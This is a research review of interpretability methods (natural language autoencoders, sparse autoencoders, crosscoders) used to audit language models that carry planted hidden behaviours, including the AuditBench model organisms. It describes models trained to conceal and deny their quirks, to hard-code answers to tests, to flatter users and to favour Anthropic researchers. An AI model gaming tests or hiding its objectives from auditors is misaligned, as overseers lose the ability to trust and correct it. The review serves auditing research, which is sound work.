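This fits the earlier failure of the SAE trained without the synthetic documents, since ordinary text has many recipes with chocolate but hardly ever mentions documented flaws of reward models. The NLA's training text had the same gap, but a verbalizer can put "reward model" and "bias" next to each other without a dictionary entry for the combination. In principle an SAE can also represent a rare idea by activating several broader features at once, but the auditor then has to pick those features out of everything else active on the token and guess what they mean together.

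The more hopeful result with feature 30277 came from a different model and SAE, and researchers who knew the secret chose the feature. The agents in the rerun had to notice the useful evidence themselves, which is a better test of discovery.

The comparison is weaker evidence about methods that don't use the model's internals. The 3% rate is what Sonnet 4.6 achieved with the tools and instructions it had. A more inventive auditor that thought to try third-person sampling, which had sometimes exposed the biases in the original game, might do much better and need the NLA less.

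Agents that could search only the pretraining corpus did very well, and adding the NLA didn't help. They often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Oddly, they did better with this corpus alone than with all the training data. Sonnet 4.6 seemed to treat the later stages of training as the source of bad behaviour, so when it had data from those stages it mostly searched there instead of in the pretraining corpus. Removing that data therefore gave the agents a hint about where to search. The NLA did raise the success rate for agents with the full data, perhaps by pointing them towards the right search terms.

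### A verbalizer that had read the documents

The SAE and the NLA were trained on the same kind of data, but only the NLA's weights contained information about the Oxford study before that training. The researchers had copied its verbalizer and reconstructor from the misaligned model, which had already learned about the study. When the verbalizer mentioned the study, it may have been describing information in the activation, or a faint hint in the activation may have been enough to trigger what was stored in the verbalizer's own weights.

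This may not matter much for a practical audit, since anyone who has the model can also copy it, and the agents uncovered the secret without the training documents. It does matter for the claim that the activation contained the secret, and for other kinds of model. The builders taught this model its secret in plain English, including a name for the phenomenon, whereas a model that picked up a similar goal from rewards alone might have no words for it.

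Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the layer made a large difference. The team also trained NLAs about two-thirds of the way through the model, whose descriptions often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. The SAE had the same shortcoming at the earlier layer. If these NLAs also started from the misaligned model, they had the same memories, so what the earlier layer contained must also have affected the results.

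In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used NLAs made for ordinary open models to study versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the ordinary model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and gave the verbalizer the difference. For most of the fine-tuned models, at least some descriptions named the secret word, although the verbalizer had never been through the fine-tuning. But the secrets were words like "moon" and "salt", which every language model knows. A verbalizer copied from an ordinary Haiku model would not know about the invented Oxford study, so running one on the misaligned model's activations would show how much of the Haiku result depended on the verbalizer's memory.

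The choice of layer is itself a weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the earlier layer because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias there. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no such finding to guide them and might have to train NLAs at several depths. The NLA's success is therefore partly due to earlier work with features, even though the SAE in the rerun did not help.

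### Why Claude answered in Russian

Because the secret was planted, the researchers had an answer to check against. The method was also used on a problem nobody had planted, during testing of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early training versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. In one example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model replied in Russian to a distressed message from someone drinking vodka at night while their mother slept in the next room.

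Vodka seemed an obvious trigger, but the descriptions pointed to something earlier. At the word "next", well before the vodka, the description was that the text "opens with Russian". At "sitting" it referred to broken English, probably translated from Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. (The system card calls the tool an activation oracle. That name usually means a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but this one wrote free descriptions.)

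The researchers then searched the descriptions from five conversations, each of which had ended in a different language, for the names of languages. In each conversation, the language of the eventual reply came up persistently, long before the model began writing in it. Other foreign languages rarely came up, so the tool was not just mentioning languages at random.

This suggested a cause in the training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would learn to look for signs of a user's "real" language and reply in it. The researchers found examples of exactly this kind in the fine-tuning data, which is good confirmation because the data existed independently of the NLA. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

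An SAE could have contributed to this discovery, though it wasn't necessary. The system card reports that a feature for Russia also became active at the word "next". An investigator looking at the features would have had the same early clue, but with less detail, because "Russia" does not suggest a translation the way "likely translated from Russian" does. A simpler method might also have worked. Once people had seen English prompts answered in Russian, they could have run a language detector over the fine-tuning data and listed every pair in which the prompt and answer were in different languages. But they would have had to suspect the data first, and the NLA gave the team a specific reason to do so.

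Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a related argument for unprompted descriptions. They find it hard to imagine a question that would have led a typical activation oracle to mention Russian. If they had asked whether the model thought the user was Russian, the oracle might have answered yes because of the question alone. An NLA receives no such cue, so its mention of Russian is better evidence. Proponents of SAEs make the same argument for open-ended discovery, though an NLA has no dictionary.

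### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false claims. One description, for a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the text had no such line. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

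The descriptions are right more often about the general theme of a text than about names or quotations, and their false statements are usually related to the subject. Statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and use other methods to check what they find. They worked out these rules on statements about the input text, which anyone can check, and the rules may not hold for statements about what the model intends or believes.

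Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, trace the problem to the training objective. A description is rewarded for identifying an activation, which it can do while being wrong about what the activation does. They imagine an activation described as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the list of words alone. The claim about softening bad news could then be false without reducing the reward, and a careful reader would still take it for the explanation.

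Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some evidence that the truth of statements in a description affects reconstruction. Deleting a true statement harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false statement on a related subject also harmed it more than deleting a false statement on an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect these results if reconstruction depends on how close a statement is to the right subject, since true statements are usually the closest.

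*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor of a publicly released NLA to test which account best fitted an activation. The right account scored higher than accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival differed from it by a single false claim, the right account scored higher only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 cases. That is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, and could easily be luck. The right accounts were the verbalizer's own descriptions, and mistakes already in them may have blurred the comparison. Even so, a good reconstruction is weak evidence for any one detail in a description.

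The verbalizer and the reconstructor may also develop a private code, attaching meanings to phrases that a human reader would not guess. In an artificial setting where the truth was known, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs trained together consistently developed such codes and relied on false wording to carry information. The NLAs for Claude show little sign of this. Paraphrasing their descriptions, shuffling the snippets or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. Rewording an account also made little difference in Denamganaï's test.

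Šekrst and Geld also object to the advice to check NLA findings by other means. They say it works for ordinary behaviour, as in the language case, but not for hidden objectives, because nobody knows in advance what a production model's hidden objectives are. This seems too pessimistic, because an objective affects what a model does, and an auditor can test for those effects without already knowing the objective. If an NLA suggested that a model was trying to please reward models, the auditor could check whether it followed newly revealed reward-model preferences, as researchers had already done with the Haiku model. A belief that never affects what a model does would be much harder to check.

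### What it costs to read every token

Training an NLA requires reinforcement learning on two language models at once. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, not counting the warm start. Developers may not need to repeat this for every new version of a model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that most lightly fine-tuned models could use the original model's NLA with little loss, but reconstruction got noticeably worse for Llama 3.3 70B, and the NLA became unusable for a version of Qwen with heavy further training on code.

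Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce about five million tokens of description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical to read in full. An SAE needs only a small calculation per token, so it can run over far more text. An auditor with an NLA has to choose which tokens to read. In the Haiku audit, earlier work had already shown that the best place to look was the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

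## Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Both audits of the Haiku model investigated the same secret, so their results may not carry over to other secrets. In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a set of 56 model organisms with 14 hidden behaviours between them, to compare auditing tools across many targets. They gave an auditing agent one extra tool at a time and counted how often it found the planted behaviour. The SAE helped very little, and the best tools did not use the model's internals.

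### The models

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user or trying to form an emotional bond, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

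The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they fine-tuned the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they fine-tuned it on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, similar to the documents about the Oxford study.

Many of the models confessed to their planted behaviours too easily. Sheshadri and colleagues report that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. The researchers used two kinds of training to prevent this. For both, one language model tried to extract confessions from the target model and another rewrote them to reveal nothing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the target to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions,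 as examples to avoid. After KTO, the confession rate was about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for transcript-trained models. Combining the two ways of planting with the two ways of concealing gives four versions of each of the 14 behaviours.

### The investigator and its tools

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The researchers told it that PRISM-4 had a planted behaviour but not which one. In all 13 tool settings, it could chat with the target and write system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them captured the behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each of the 56 targets in each setting, for a total of 11,648 runs.

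Allowing ten guesses suits a test of hypothesis generation, because a tool is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A real auditor would have to check all ten, so a tool could score highly here without saving work.

| Tool | What it adds to ordinary chat |
|---|---|
| Prefilling | The agent writes the first words of the target's answer |
| User persona sampling | The target writes the user's next message |
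| Text completion | The target continues plain text, with no chat format |
| Petri | The agent reads 50 conversations that another auditing agent has had with the target |
| Scaffolded versions of the first three | A second model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and returns the target's responses |
| Honesty steering | The agent sees a second answer, steered towards honesty |
| Prefill steering | The agent sees a second answer, steered with a direction derived from prefills that draw out confessions |
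| Logit lens | The agent sees which words the target's activations would predict partway through the model |
| Activation oracle | The agent reads answers from a model trained to describe the target's activations |

### How the SAE tool worked

The researchers used an SAE that Goodfire released for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, along with Goodfire's names for its features. They ran each target on 50 fixed prompts, took the activations at layer 50, and kept the 50 most active features at every token. If each prompt had only 20 tokens, that would be 50 × 20 × 50 = 50,000 entries, far too many for an agent to read.

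Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore filtered the list. It first removed features for punctuation, syntax and other generic patterns. It then scored each token from 0 to 1 on how well its features fitted a common theme, and the researchers discarded tokens that scored below 0.4. They tried eleven thresholds and found that lower ones let in too much noise, while higher ones removed too many tokens.

This design could miss a good deal because the prompts are questions about the model itself, such as what it is not allowed to say. A behaviour that depends on a particular topic or user might not show up in the activations on those prompts. The tool also took no input, so an agent that had just received a suspicious answer about foreign policy could not use it to check which features were active in that answer.

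The filters probably removed useful features too. Their instructions exclude generic AI behaviours and the assistant's style of communication, but several of the planted behaviours, such as flattery and growing steadily more peppy, are matters of style. Similarly, if a single feature for Russia were active among dozens of unrelated ones, the whole token would probably get a low theme score and be removed, even though an auditor would want to see a feature that doesn't fit its surroundings.

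Most importantly, the tool ranked features by how active they were, without comparing that activity with ordinary Llama's. A feature that is strongly active in every version of Llama would rank high even if fine-tuning had not changed it.

### Varied prompts did best

With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three scaffolded tools raised this to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. (Figures differ somewhat between versions of the results, and the announcement in March 2026 put chat alone at about 37%.)

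SAEs helped little on any of the four types of target. Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs, like the logit lens and honesty steering, helped the agent find some behaviours but made it worse at finding others. Activation oracles were the best white-box tool. On document-trained models with SFT concealment, they beat chat alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours, and prefill steering did so for 6.

How hard a model was to audit depended heavily on how it was trained. Document-trained models with SFT concealment were the easiest and transcript-trained models with KTO were the hardest. On the hardest models, agents with an extra tool often did worse than agents without one, because the tools produced little useful evidence and many false leads. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar divide with a later method that does not use an SAE. That method did much better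 than earlier methods on document-trained models but stayed close to the baseline on transcript-trained ones.

The favouritism towards Anthropic researchers is a good example of a behaviour the agent found without using the model's internals. The agent rarely found it through chat, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user persona sampling, in which the target writes the user's messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and in all 16 on the transcript-trained one. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tried users from different AI companies and saw the difference in treatment. Nobody had told the agent to look for employers, so this was the kind of open-ended search that proponents of SAEs have in mind, and it required only text from the model.

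The researchers also found, and independently confirmed, a flaw they had not planted or known about. They found it without an SAE, by having a language model read 11,060 of the agent's transcripts and look for odd behaviour other than the intended one. In about a fifth of them, the target continued past the end of its answer and wrote a reply from the user. Nearly all of these transcripts came from KTO models. The cause was a bug in the KTO data, where on average 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of answers with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a small set of test prompts.

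### Opposition to AI regulation

The best example of the SAE tool being useful involves a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In the document-trained version with SFT concealment, the tool's list included features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent asked about AI policy and kept asking until it found that the model was biased against regulation of AI in particular.

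The size of the benefit is uncertain. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the agent never found this behaviour through chat alone and found it in 3 of 16 runs with the SAE. In another version of the results, it found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and 8 of 16 with it. If the SAE made no difference, a gap at least as large as 3 against 0 would occur about 23% of the time, and one at least as large as 8 against 1 about 1.5% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The second result is weaker evidence than the 1.5% suggests, because the researchers could choose their example from 56 models, and a gap this large could easily occur by chance in at least one of them.

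The agent's path from the features to the right question is better evidence that the SAE helped. But the features may not have reflected the planted behaviour. One of the 50 prompts tells the model that an AI safety researcher is interviewing it, which might activate features for AI policy in ordinary Llama too. Running the same prompts through ordinary Llama would settle this.

This model was also one of the 12 that the researchers used to develop their tools and to set the SAE's threshold of 0.4. They developed the other tools on the same models, so the comparison between tools is probably still fair, but the SAE might do worse on a behaviour it had not been tuned on.

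Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles led the agent to the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. In the March version, scaffolded user persona sampling succeeded in all 16 runs and prefill steering succeeded in 5. In the other version, two prompting tools each succeeded in 15. An SAE was therefore useful but not necessary for this discovery, and an auditor limited to one tool should have chosen a different one.

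### Hard-coded test cases

Another behaviour is cheating on programming problems that are impossible to solve. The model writes code that returns the expected answers to the known tests and presents it as a complete solution. The SAE tool's list included a closely related feature, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". In response, the agent asked ordinary questions about puzzles and coding, and it did not find the behaviour.

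The two cases probably differ in what the agent has to do once it has a topic. It can find out the model's opinion of AI regulation by asking a few questions about it. Questions about programming will mostly get good answers, because the model cheats only when it cannot solve the problem. To find the cheating, the agent has to consider that the model might cheat, set it an impossible task with visible tests, and read the code it writes. The feature's name gives the agent a topic but none of these steps.

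This is a general weakness of features as hypotheses, because most of their names are topics, while a hidden behaviour is usually something a model does under certain conditions. The auditor has to work out what the model does and when, and that may be the hardest part.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they also tested each tool without the agent. A language model that knew the planted behaviour read the tool's output and judged whether that output would help an auditor who did not know the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but failed to improve the agent's success rate.

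They give three reasons. Agents used good tools too little, typically trying user persona sampling only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. Noisy tools also misled them. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents spent their effort investigating these. Finally, agents had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis, as with the hard-coded tests.

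The first reason hardly applies to the SAE, because its tool returned one fixed list and an agent gained nothing by calling it again. The other two reasons do apply. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the lists contain many features and that an agent has to work out which ones matter without knowing what it is looking for.

Part of the gap may come from the judge. It was told to imagine an auditor with no prior knowledge, but it had already read the answer, which is hard to ignore. For example, a feature about programming contests looks like an obvious clue to someone who knows that the model cheats on programming tests.

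The gap also appears with natural language autoencoders. The forum post *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* describes a test of them on the same family of models. A language model asked to guess the behaviour from the autoencoders' descriptions alone never identified opposition to AI regulation, but a separate test found strong evidence of the behaviour 16% of the time. For models that leave exploitable loopholes in the reward functions they write, the figures were 0% and 34%. These numbers are rough because each model had only five runs.

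### The SAE, the tool or the agent?

The fault could lie with the agent rather than the SAEs. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable one might have connected programming contests to impossible problems without help. The agent's instructions may also have mattered. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), in which auditors received material such as a codebase and transcripts, found that automated auditing can be sensitive to the context the auditor receives. Sheshadri and colleagues expect further work on the agent to improve its results and think the gap may narrow as agents get better.

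The activation oracle results suggest that this is not the full explanation. The oracle tool had nearly the same design as the SAE tool, with the same 50 prompts, no input from the agent and a fixed set of results, though it read layer 40 instead of layer 50. With it, the same agent found opposition to AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs. So in this case the prompts did bring out enough evidence, and Haiku 4.5 was able to use it. It was less able to use a list of feature names. In the Haiku audit, Sonnet 4.6, a stronger agent, also got no reliable help from an SAE.

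The prompting tools outperformed the white-box tools on AuditBench, even though the benchmark should have favoured white-box tools in two ways. First, the concealment training trained the models not to confess in their answers, but did nothing directly to hide information in their activations. Second, narrow fine-tuning tends to leave readable traces in a model's activations, so Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults arise more diffusely.

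The best results so far on AuditBench come from a method that does not depend on a dictionary. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many models to have different known behaviours, then trained a single small add-on that made all of them state what they had learned. The add-on also worked on models that other researchers had fine-tuned in very different ways.

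The main results come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B, which limits how far they generalise. That model had quirks of its own before anyone planted more, so an agent might report a real fault and get no credit for it. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) later tested 13 of these, requiring each to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen did. Only 7 passed. If some of the Llama models also show their planted behaviours too weakly, an agent may sometimes have failed because there was little to find.

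On balance, the result is strong evidence against giving an agent a filtered list of a model's most active features to find a hidden behaviour. It is weaker evidence against other uses of SAEs. For example, none of the 13 settings gave the agent SAE features ranked by a comparison with ordinary Llama.

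## Comparing a base model with its chat version

Model diffing is the search for systematic differences between two models. It includes the comparison with the original model that AuditBench's SAE tool left out. Programmers review software in a similar way when they approve one version and then read only the lines that change. Fine-tuning uses far less compute than pretraining, so its effects should be easier to understand than the whole model. Many worrying behaviors, such as flattering the user, also appear or grow during fine-tuning.

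Much of the early work compared a base model with its chat version. A base model has only learned to continue text. Its developer turns it into a chat model by fine-tuning it to answer users, follow instructions and refuse some requests. The pair is convenient to study, but researchers already know roughly how the two models differ, so a method can produce sensible results that add nothing new.

### One dictionary for two models

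Two separately trained SAEs are hard to compare, because the same concept may be feature 500 in one dictionary and feature 9,000 in the other. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoided this problem by training one dictionary for both models. Their crosscoder takes the activations of the two models on the same text, x_base and x_chat, and turns them into a single list of feature values z. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from that list:

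x̂_base = b_base + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + …

x̂_chat = b_chat + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

Each feature therefore has one value per token but two directions, u in the base model and v in the chat model. Training minimises

L = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σ z_j (‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖)

where ‖u_j‖ is the length (norm) of u_j. If a concept exists only in the chat model, u_j does nothing to rebuild the base activation and only adds to the penalty, so training should shrink it to zero. The relative decoder norm measures how far this has gone:

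r_j = ½ × (1 + (‖v_j‖ − ‖u_j‖) / max(‖v_j‖, ‖u_j‖))

Suppose a feature has v = (3, 4), with length 5, and u = (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. Then r = ½ × (1 + 4.5/5) = 0.95, so the feature belongs almost entirely to the chat model. If u were either (3, 4) or (−3, −4), r would be 0.5, because r depends only on the vectors' lengths. A "shared" feature can therefore point in opposite directions in the two models.

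Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand features specific to each model and most of the rest shared. Some of the features specific to the base model represented kinds of conversation that Claude is trained not to have, but most of the model-specific features were not immediately interpretable. A few thousand shared features had directions that were nearly unrelated or opposed in the two models. The team suspected that these features represented existing concepts that the chat model used in new ways.

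### How a shared concept can look exclusive

Part of the three-group pattern came from the training loss rather than from the models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues identified two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look as if only the chat model has it, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). They call a feature "chat-only" if r is above 0.9, which means its base direction is less than a fifth as long as its chat direction.

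One error is complete shrinkage. Take an invented concept that contributes 10 units to the chat activation and 4 to the base activation, and suppose that its feature value is 1 and λ is 8. Considered alone, the base direction's length n adds

(4 − n)² + 8n

to the loss. This is smallest at n = 0, where it equals 16. The same calculation for the chat model gives a length of 6. Each length has lost λ/2 = 4 units, which leaves nothing of the base direction, so r is 1. The true contributions would give r = 0.8, outside the chat-only range. The missing 4 units end up in the base model's reconstruction error.

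The penalty that causes this weakness also helps make crosscoders useful for comparison. It sums the lengths of a feature's two directions, ‖u‖ + ‖v‖, so the pressure on a short direction stays constant all the way to zero. This helps separate the two models' features, but it also removes weak directions that ought to remain. Lindsey and colleagues could have penalised the joint length √(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) instead, but the pressure on a short direction would then fade as it approached zero, and few features would become exclusive to one model.

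The other error, latent decoupling, splits one concept into two features. Suppose both models represent a concept with a direction of length 3. A single shared feature with value 1 adds 3 + 3 = 6 to the penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each with value 1, also add 3 + 3 = 6 and rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss is the same either way.

Splitting a shared concept into one feature per model can even reduce the number of features needed. If the models use the concept on overlapping but different sets of texts, describing this clearly takes three features, one for the texts in common and one for each model's own texts. Two features can cover the same uses at the same penalty, one for all the chat model's uses and the other for all the base model's. The label "chat-only" is then wrong for every text in the overlap, because the base model uses the concept there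 too.

### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues needed a way to check a supposed chat-only feature without relying on the lengths of its directions. Their method, latent scaling, takes the feature's direction in the chat model and asks how much of it would best account for the base model's activations. Over many tokens i, it finds the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β z_j(i) v_j − x_base(i)‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

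β_base = Σ z_j(i) (v_j · x_base(i)) / (‖v_j‖² Σ z_j(i)²)

Replacing x_base with x_chat gives β_chat. The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat should be near 0 for a feature found only in the chat model and near 1 for one that both models have equally. In the invented example, v has length 6, and the concept contributes 4 units in the base model and 10 in the chat model. If nothing else in the activations lies along v, β_base is 4/6, β_chat is 10/6 and ν is 0.4. The test thus recovers the base model's 4 units, which the crosscoder had reduced to zero.

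The researchers repeated the fit on two parts of the activations, the reconstruction and the reconstruction error, to find out which error had occurred. If the concept appears in the base model's reconstruction error, training has probably shrunk its direction away. If it appears in the reconstruction, other features already represent it, which suggests decoupling. The researchers accepted a feature as truly specific to the chat model if the ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

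They applied the test to Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a crosscoder with 73,728 features at layer 13 of 26. The original design, with the L1 penalty described above, produced 3,176 chat-only features, of which 2,132 (67.1%) failed the test and 1,044 passed. It also produced 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature with nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were strongly active mainly on different texts, so some of the pairs reflect a real difference in how the models use a concept.

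The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a top-k rule that keeps the largest feature values across a batch of tokens. At an average of 100 active features per token, it keeps the 100,000 largest values in a batch of 1,000 tokens. BatchTopK does not penalize the length of a direction, which removes the cause of shrinkage. A split concept also takes up two of the available places instead of one. This crosscoder produced only 134 chat-only features, one of which failed.

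The L1 crosscoder still had more surviving features by this count, 1,044 compared with 133 for the BatchTopK crosscoder. The claim that BatchTopK finds more such features comes from comparing lists of equal length. When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, more of them passed than on the L1 list at every threshold they tried. Many true chat features in the BatchTopK crosscoder must therefore have relative norms below 0.9.

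The L1 list is a poor starting point for collecting hypotheses because two of every three entries are false leads. These errors come from the training loss, so more text would not remove them, though it might remove chance differences. The worst-affected features were also harder to interpret, which may explain some of the puzzling features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Two Llama models showed the same pattern.

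### Do these features account for chat behaviour?

A feature can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on its answers. To test this, the researchers edited the base model's activation, replacing the base version of each feature in a chosen set S with its chat version:

x_S = x_base + Σ z_j (v_j − u_j), summed over the features in S

They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and compared the next-token predictions this produced with those of the real chat model, using KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. For each crosscoder, they ranked 3,176 features and tested the top and bottom halves. If the ranking is meaningful, the top half should bring the predictions closer to the chat model's.

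*Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder and Dumas, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the values for 512 conversations. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage reductions it reports.

| What changes in the base activation | KL over whole answers | KL over nine early tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.282 | 1.047 |
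| L1, top half by relative norm | 0.241 | 0.740 |
| L1, bottom half by relative norm | 0.242 | 0.619 |
| BatchTopK, top half by relative norm | 0.230 | about 0.52 |
| BatchTopK, bottom half by relative norm | 0.267 | about 0.98 |
| Chat activations at template tokens only | 0.239 | 0.507 |

In the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by relative norm did not help identify the important ones, and over the early tokens the bottom half even did better than the top half. Ranking the same features by latent scaling did identify the important ones. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, relative norm worked well. This difference may come partly from the features being ranked. Every L1 feature had a relative norm above 0.9, while all but 134 of the BatchTopK features were below 0.9, so the BatchTopK ranking covered a much wider range.

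Both crosscoders missed a good deal. Replacing all their features removed 59% of the divergence over whole answers and 78% over the early tokens. Over whole answers, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct was slightly more useful for reducing the divergence than the part it did reconstruct. An investigator who reads only the features will miss whatever is in the unreconstructed part.

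### False claims, refusals and personal questions

The chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to name. One was active when a user said the Eiffel Tower was in Texas but not when the user said it was in Paris. Another responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and only weakly to "When are people scared?" Others were for jokes, missing information, requests to summarise or rewrite a text, and the length of answer the user wanted.

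Several features concerned refusal. One was active for a request to build a bomb but not for a hostile remark about French people, while another was active for the remark but not the request. The researchers strengthened each feature in turn while asking the model how to make cheese. With the first strengthened, the model said it could not give instructions because cheesemaking required special knowledge and safety precautions. With the second, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it still went on to discuss making cheese.

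None of these behaviours was surprising, since chat models are meant to refuse dangerous requests and correct mistakes, and a few questions would have revealed them. The separate refusal features are more informative about how the model works, particularly because earlier research had described refusal as depending on a single direction. Steering confirmed that the two features lead to different excuses. The researchers did not test whether another method, such as sorting the model's refusals by their stated reasons, would have suggested the same distinction.

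The result about template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, was less obvious. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on these tokens, so the researchers tried copying the chat model's activations there and keeping the base model's everywhere else. As the table shows, this worked about as well as adding the 1,588 features in the better half of the BatchTopK list. The researchers therefore got the hypothesis from the crosscoder but confirmed it with an experiment that didn't use a dictionary. In related work at about the same time, Leong and colleagues found that refusals depend on information gathered at these tokens.

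Noticing this depended on the choice of text. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier L1 crosscoder for the same two models. It used plain speaker labels because the official markers often broke the base model. Kissane and colleagues suspected that some chat features might be most active on the omitted markers. The crosscoder had 265 chat-only features among 16,384, but it could not have shown the importance of markers that never appeared in its data.

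*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports a strange finding about Gemma that didn't require any features. The researchers replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's, a few at a time, and asked the hybrids who had trained them. The early hybrids answered ChatGPT by OpenAI. The hybrid correctly identified itself as Gemma, trained by Google, only after about 20 to 25 layers had been replaced. The researchers guess that the chat layers represent being a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers turn this into the chatbot most familiar from their training data.

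### Subtracting one model from the other

Fixing the penalty does not remove a crosscoder's bias toward shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. The dictionary will include this feature rather than one that reduces the error by 1.0 in a single model, although the second may be what an investigator wants to find.

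The features that do win a place tend to be broad. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that model-specific features in their crosscoders were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on unrelated texts. They could reproduce this in artificial data by giving the crosscoder too few features for the number of concepts. A model-specific feature then had to cover several concepts to earn its place. A rare habit of one model, which is what an audit might be looking for, is at a disadvantage. (Dedicated feature crosscoders, a later design, reserve part of the dictionary for each model.)

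Dumas and colleagues therefore tried ordinary SAEs, first training one on the chat model alone and using latent scaling to select the features that were weak or absent in the base model. This gave many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder, and they did not activate unusually often. But the SAE has to cover the entire chat model before anyone can look for differences, and the method works poorly for concepts that both models represent but the chat model uses in new situations.

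Their other SAE, the diff-SAE, learns from the difference x_chat − x_base. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out, so the whole dictionary can describe what changed. In the same kind of KL test, the diff-SAE's reconstruction removed 88% of the divergence and its error removed 30%. For the crosscoder, both figures were 60%. The two figures need not add up to 100%. A diff-SAE with only 2,304 features still removed 82%, so the diff-SAE's success did not depend on a larger dictionary.

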